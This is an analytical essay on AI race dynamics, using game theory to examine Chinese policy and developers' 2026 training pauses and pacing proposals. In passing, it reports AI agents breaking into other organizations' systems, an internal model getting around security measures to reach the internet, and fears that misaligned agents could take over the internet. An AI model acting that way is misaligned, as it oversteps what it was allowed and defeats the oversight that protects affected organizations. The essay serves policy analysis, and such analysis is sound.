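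In her 2026 essay, Grace distinguishes how people behave from what is in their interest. Chess champions playing chess aren't in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, several cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. She objects most to using the word "race" to justify imposing large risks on other people or not even trying to persuade rivals to slow down.

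This is a good reason not to infer a prisoner's dilemma just because companies are rushing. But it doesn't show that a developer should slow down alone if its rival really is racing.

People who warn that talk of an AI race could start one mostly say that China isn't racing. But Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to China back to 2017, and if such talk were strongly self-fulfilling, China should be racing by now. Any self-fulfilling effect therefore seems to have been slow, perhaps because China lacked the chips to respond or because its leaders discounted the talk as lobbying.

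Direct evidence that race talk does harm in China is thin. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just as the United States published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it suggests that race talk might do harm partly by weakening those in the rival country who argue for restraint.

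### Experiments with labels

In the best-known experiment on how a game's name affects play, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (*The Name of the Game*, 2004) had American students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They told some students that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game. The payoffs were identical, but about a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. The researchers also found a large effect of labels among Israeli pilots.

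People who knew the players couldn't predict which of them would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. Governments could make the same mistake if they focus on a rival's character and give little thought to how the two sides describe their situation.

Judging by the payoffs alone, the label should have made no difference, because defecting in the last round always earns more and players can work backward from there. Either the label changed how much players cared about each other, or it changed what they expected each other to do. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these explanations in *Social Framing Effects*. They too found more cooperation in a Community Game, this time compared with a Stock Market Game. But the difference vanished when the players moved one after the other, and when only one of them had a choice. If the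 label had made people more generous, it should still have mattered in those versions. Their results suggest that the label works mainly by changing expectations.

Race talk would work that way in a stag hunt. Many players seem to have wanted to cooperate if the other person would, so for them the game was a stag hunt, even though the monetary payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. At an accident risk of 40%, a drop in p from two thirds to one third would be enough to turn a pause into a race.

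Generalizing from students to governments is still a big leap. The students had little to go on besides the game's name, so it could strongly affect their expectations, whereas a government has spies, satellites and years of experience with its rival. In Han and Fernández Domingos's race experiment with human participants, everyone played a company in a race, so the experiment can't show whether a different description would have made them more careful.

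### Two misjudged rivals

The Manhattan Project shows how a false belief can start a race, and that correcting the belief may not end it. In 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb became a main reason for the project. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Allies didn't know this. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost nobody else did.

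This is close to a real test of whether a developer would keep racing after its rival had stopped, and the United States did. By then it had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan. So the mistake helps explain why the race began, but correcting it wasn't enough to end the race.

The missile gap followed a similar course. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead contributed to an arms race. The United States kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that it was far ahead. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to compensate for being behind, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

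The original mistake was only one cause of this, since the two countries had plenty of other reasons to arm. But a race can create interests and fears that outlast the belief that started it. If the same is true of AI, correcting a false belief about a rival will help much more before a race than during one.

### Is China's government racing?

AGI is a small part of China's published plans. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes only a cautious commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials who want AI used throughout the economy, in forms that the state can monitor and steer. According to *China Is Running a Different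 AI Race* (Osaji, 2026), Beijing still invests in new AI but doesn't assume that the country with the most powerful model will dominate.

Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, but spending is harder to hide and supports the same conclusion. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* compares the two countries and cites $650 billion of AI spending announced by four American companies for 2026. After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to limit chip imports unless it was more worried about depending on a rival for them.

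CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees with part of this account. Its researchers say that China is spreading AI through society and pursuing AGI at the same time, with state support for several routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. This range of support may mean that the Chinese government is patient about AGI rather than uninterested in it.

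Chinese companies are openly ambitious. According to Brookings, people in China generally don't talk about AGI, but the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with the US on AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) noted that by November the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression was that Chinese companies had started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

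China's government wants to lead in AI, and some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the state is racing to build superintelligence so that it can dominate the world. Americans have nevertheless proposed policies on the assumption that it is. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. One critic, defending their own record in the discussion of *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, said that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it.

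Even if China isn't racing to build superintelligence, it might not pause after a warning and could keep improving its models at an ordinary pace. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has less reason to race for it, but also less reason to stop because of the danger.

Recent Chinese statements about the danger of AI are therefore more relevant to p than the absence of AGI from economic plans. On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI might develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Four days later, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. Both are modest evidence that China might accept a pause. But jacquesthibs points out that the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down and may not reflect a change of policy, and China's own record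 of the leaders' meeting added little detail.

### When the race is real

There is good evidence of a race between AI developers. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and the top place in Artificial Analysis's index changed hands within three weeks in the autumn of 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that American companies are racing one another, and that rivalry between the United States and China is inevitable for now. Companies would still have commercial reasons to finish first even if people stopped calling it a race.

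Mistaken trust can also do a developer more harm than mistaken suspicion. In the stag hunt with an accident risk of 30%, a developer that races because it wrongly expects its rival to race gets 0.70 instead of 0.75, a loss of 0.05. One that pauses because it wrongly expects its rival to pause gets 0.35 instead of 0.525, a loss of 0.175. The second loss is three and a half times the first, which is why the threshold is as high as 78%.

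The Cold War has examples of this mistake too. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in 1953, but it tested one in 1949. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme.

The comparison changes if each side can see what the other does and respond. A rival that would have paused may start racing when it sees the suspicious developer race. The suspicious developer then loses 0.225, the whole difference between a mutual pause and a mutual race. A developer that has paused by mistake can start again, and it loses less than 0.175 if it notices in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on such responses when they argue that a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race. They point to signs from 2025 that an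 all-out race hadn't begun, such as researchers still moving between countries and companies still releasing their models' weights. Their argument is weakest where a rival can hide its progress or win before anyone responds.

A country can take a rival seriously without speeding up. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several analysts responded to DeepSeek's success by calling for tighter controls on China rather than a faster American programme. Such controls can backfire. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Better intelligence is less provocative, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends tracking Chinese data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling and the work of leading researchers, partly because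 Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past. The same information would also show if China really was speeding up.

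## What developers said and did after the warnings of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers had accidents that gave them a reason to slow down, and they said publicly when they would do so. Some also paused training. The statements fit more than one game, so the pauses are the better evidence, although they were short and no developer made its pause depend on what its rivals did.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

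On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever other developers did, it wouldn't train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet.

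One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

All of this means that P (the payoff when everyone races) is greater than S (the payoff for slowing down alone), which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Adding "we would slow down if others did" doesn't settle which game the companies are in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same and mean that it would sign a deal binding everyone.

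The promises that replaced the old one are more specific. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, makes them depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | A leader can afford to pause alone |
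| All competitors with similar models have strong safety measures | To delay until it matches them | R is greater than T |
| Close competitors have weak measures | Nothing firm, though it would "strongly consider" pausing | P is probably greater than S |

The last two rows together describe a stag hunt. But the first two promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also warns that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive competitor could release Anthropic from it.

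If every developer made the second promise, they could all pause or all race without breaking it. Conditional pledges can reassure a developer that its rivals won't exploit its restraint, but they don't get any developer to pause first.

An unconditional pledge would do that if rivals believed it. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes a "rather negative" first reaction, but notes that Anthropic hadn't weakened its existing protections. In a stag hunt, a conditional pledge should be easier to believe than an unconditional one, since keeping it is in the company's interest. However, Anthropic has less credibility than it had in January, and its chief executive and board can rewrite this pledge as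 they rewrote the last one.

### The training pauses

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. On July 28, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down.

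The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Private worry can't create common knowledge, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

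OpenAI paused some of its *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mills and Sabin's (2026) *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and other work.

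Two close rivals each stopped part of their training without an agreement. A developer that makes a short, partial pause after its own accident may well be in something like a harmony game. It had a known fix to install, better monitoring, and another break-in would have led to lawsuits and regulatory action mainly against the company responsible. Both reasons apply less strongly to a long pause over a danger that everyone shares.

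The pauses didn't test reciprocity either, because Anthropic had resumed most of its training by the time it told anyone, so no rival could have joined in. Both companies had just had similar accidents, which is a simpler explanation for the pauses than the staff statement. Nolan quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wondered whether the statement deserved the credit.

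### What rivals released while one was held back

Two other episodes look more like the test of whether a developer would race past a stopped rival, but they reveal little about what either developer would have chosen, because the government was restraining both. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts that on June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. It adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

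In the second episode, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Competitors still released new models. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to November 18, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

OpenAI had delayed a product, but it was still developing AI and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Google and Anthropic were therefore competing with an active rival, so their conduct doesn't show that they prefer racing alone to a mutual pause.

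The timing is also a problem, because Google's run of releases began only days after the news about Astra, and companies train and test a model for months before releasing it. Google had almost certainly planned most of those releases before the news broke.

Holding a model back can speed up research, because the company can run experiments on chips that would have served customers and use the unreleased model to help build the next one. A company can also keep releasing finished models while it slows the training of new ones. A rival that watched only releases could therefore misjudge whether either company was speeding up or slowing down.

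### From racing to pacing

Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on September 12. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for developers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In the illustrative model, he had changed his mind about R, because a pause removes little of the risk if developers learn nothing from it.

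He gave two reasons for urgency. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. He urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If rivals took this advice, the warning would encourage more cooperation, because they would treat the incident as a flaw in shared methods instead of proof that OpenAI was careless.

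His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They gave up nothing by agreeing, and each would have had reason to agree in either game.

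On November 30, Anthropic made a larger sacrifice. Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

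Anthropic also adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports both steps. It also reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures to reach the internet. Under Anthropic's rule, a company that trained four frontier models a year would go without research help from its newest model for eight weeks of that year, though it could keep using older ones.

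A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved. Downes (2026) called this a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

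Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They ranked disaster as the worst outcome, as Brockman did in his 2018 email, and a developer in any of the five games could do the same. The statement doesn't show whether OpenAI would gamble on superintelligence to get ahead of a rival that had stopped.

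The proposed limits would be based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit while still racing in ways it doesn't capture. That matters because an agreement is easiest to sustain when developers can't get ahead through small, unnoticed breaches.

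### Should one company stop first?

While the companies discussed pacing, writers who mostly agree about the danger argued over whether a company should stop even if its rivals don't. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the exchange with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about AI must stop, and their worried employees must quit, even if the race continues without them.

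Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second is for the companies that take alignment most seriously to arrange one among themselves. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him comparing a lone pause to giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs. Here mutual disarmament is best and disarming alone is worst, as in the stag hunt that Jervis described. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse to disarm alone, and the analogy holds whether or not a country would rearm if its enemies disarmed.

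His fallback, which he calls Plan C, assumes that the careful companies play different games with different rivals. They can trust one another enough to pause together near the critical point, so among themselves they are in a stag hunt. The rest will race regardless, because they either don't believe the warnings or want the prize too much. The careful companies therefore need a lead over the rest, and they can pause only while it lasts.

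According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks stopping alone makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions. Three of them would change a developer's payoffs in the illustrative model:

- If alignment is almost hopeless under race conditions, d is close to 1. P and S are then nearly equal, and a developer loses almost nothing by stopping.
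- If racing uses up time that safety research needs, each extra racer adds danger. S can then exceed P, which makes the game chicken or harmony.
- If building the technology is simply wrong, racing has a moral cost that lowers both T and P. With an accident risk of 10% and an enmity of 0.5, a cost above 0.15 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a cost above 0.225 turns it into harmony.

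The fourth assumption, that people who quit raise awareness, concerns what everyone else will do. Mowshowitz replies that stopping could be right even if all four were false, because there are other reasons to stop. He accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that most of the chances of a good outcome may come from other paths, but he doubts that moderate pressure on companies to stop would hurt those chances.

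Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan in which one leading company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if no other company follows. The company defines the pause itself, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company.

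A pause of this kind needs much less trust. Take two developers that are already racing, with an accident risk of 30% and an enmity of 0.5. A mutual pause would be worth 0.225 more to each than the race. If one of them stopped for good and its rival carried on, it would lose 0.175, so it should stop only if it saw at least a 44% chance that its rival would follow. If a short trial cost it a tenth as much, a 7% chance would be enough. (Both figures are below the usual threshold of 78% because the rival here sees the pause before it decides, and will certainly race if nobody stops.)

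The rival may stop and later start again, so Irving's plan works best if the game is a stag hunt, or if the companies can watch each other closely and retaliate. If neither is true, the trial ends and the company has lost a few weeks.

Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep a promise to stop if others do, managers have to act on ambiguous evidence about rivals' behavior and intentions, which companies don't usually do. A company that stops on its own terms at least knows what it has promised. Anthropic's warning that it often won't know which situation it is in supports Irving's point.

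Anthropic's six-week delay is similar in size to Irving's trial but has a different purpose. The company tied the delay to its own security standards and made no promise that depended on whether other developers did the same. It also announced the delay after the delay had begun. If Anthropic starts training in January, its rivals won't learn what it would have done if they had stopped too.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C for a different reason. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he argues that it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because both start from the belief that "we are the good guys" and conclude that we should build the dangerous technology first. He judges a way of acting by whether it would still make the world better if everyone adopted it, a test he takes from Alexander's earlier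 essays.

Plan C does badly on that test when each side thinks it is the safer one. If both follow the plan, both speed up, and each takes the other's speed as further proof that the other is reckless. Buterin's argument is weaker if one side really is much safer and can show it, because the less safe developer might then prefer to let the safer one win.

Alexander answered that he does favor bargaining, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think people should then press the better side to surrender. Pace responded with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asked whether the government, having just stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

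Alexander and Pace are partly answering different questions. Alexander's analogies put the reader in the place of a competitor that can only race or give in. Pace's example puts the reader in the place of a government that can change the game by stopping both sides. Someone could consistently think that Anthropic shouldn't stop alone and that the US government should make Anthropic and its rivals stop together.

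### Changing the payoffs, and the antitrust problem

The proposals of 2026 would act on different parts of the game:

| Measure | Main effect on a developer's choice |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside every leading company | Raises p if rivals have really stopped, and exposes breaches sooner |
| Legal speed limits with penalties | Lowers T and P |
| Liability for accidents | Lowers T and P |
| Export controls on chips | Raises S, because Chinese rivals are less likely to overtake |
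| Safety research during the pause | Raises R |
| Legal permission to coordinate | Raises R, by removing the legal risk of a joint pause |

Evaluators alone would be enough only in a stag hunt, or where rivals can retaliate against a breach. In his November essay, Amodei also proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wants to keep existing liability law too, so a company that followed the new rules could still have to pay for harm it caused carelessly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on liability but objects that a company racing to the front to set an example also encourages others to race.

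Antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination among companies because it restricts agreements that limit competition. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. In the stag hunt with an accident risk of 30%, a mutual pause is worth only 0.05 more to a developer than racing while its rival pauses. If joining an agreement brought an expected legal cost above 0.05, each developer would prefer to race while its rival paused, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

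Still, the law treats such agreements with suspicion for good reason. In the simple contest for a prize, two companies earned more if both held back, even though the research was harmless. Rivals can therefore want a pact to slow down purely because it saves them money, so their enthusiasm for one isn't evidence of danger. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

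An advantage of Irving's plan is that a company that pauses by itself doesn't need an agreement. A law that imposed the same limit on everybody would also avoid the problem, and outsiders could have a say in how strict the limit was.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He says the company was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and was already doing much of the testing that Amodei wanted the government to require of others. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Trent likewise writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it keeps competitors out.

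A pause that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader more than the companies behind it, so a leader's support is weaker evidence of concern than a laggard's. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, so Altman's and Musk's favorable responses don't fit well with a plan that serves only Anthropic. But all three could gain an advantage over newcomers if the rules were expensive to follow. The six-week delay is harder to explain as self-protection, because it gives rivals time to catch up.

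Karpf's stronger argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

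If he is right, evaluators would do little to create trust. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic has really paused, and will pause too only if that estimate reaches 78%. If an independent evaluator always confirms a real pause and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time, its confirmation would raise the estimate to 91%, and the rival would pause. If a captured evaluator wrongly confirms a false pause 80% of the time, its confirmation would raise the estimate to only 56%, and the rival would race.

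In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. It can ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. That would partly answer Karpf if the government also set the penalties and the companies didn't choose their own inspectors.
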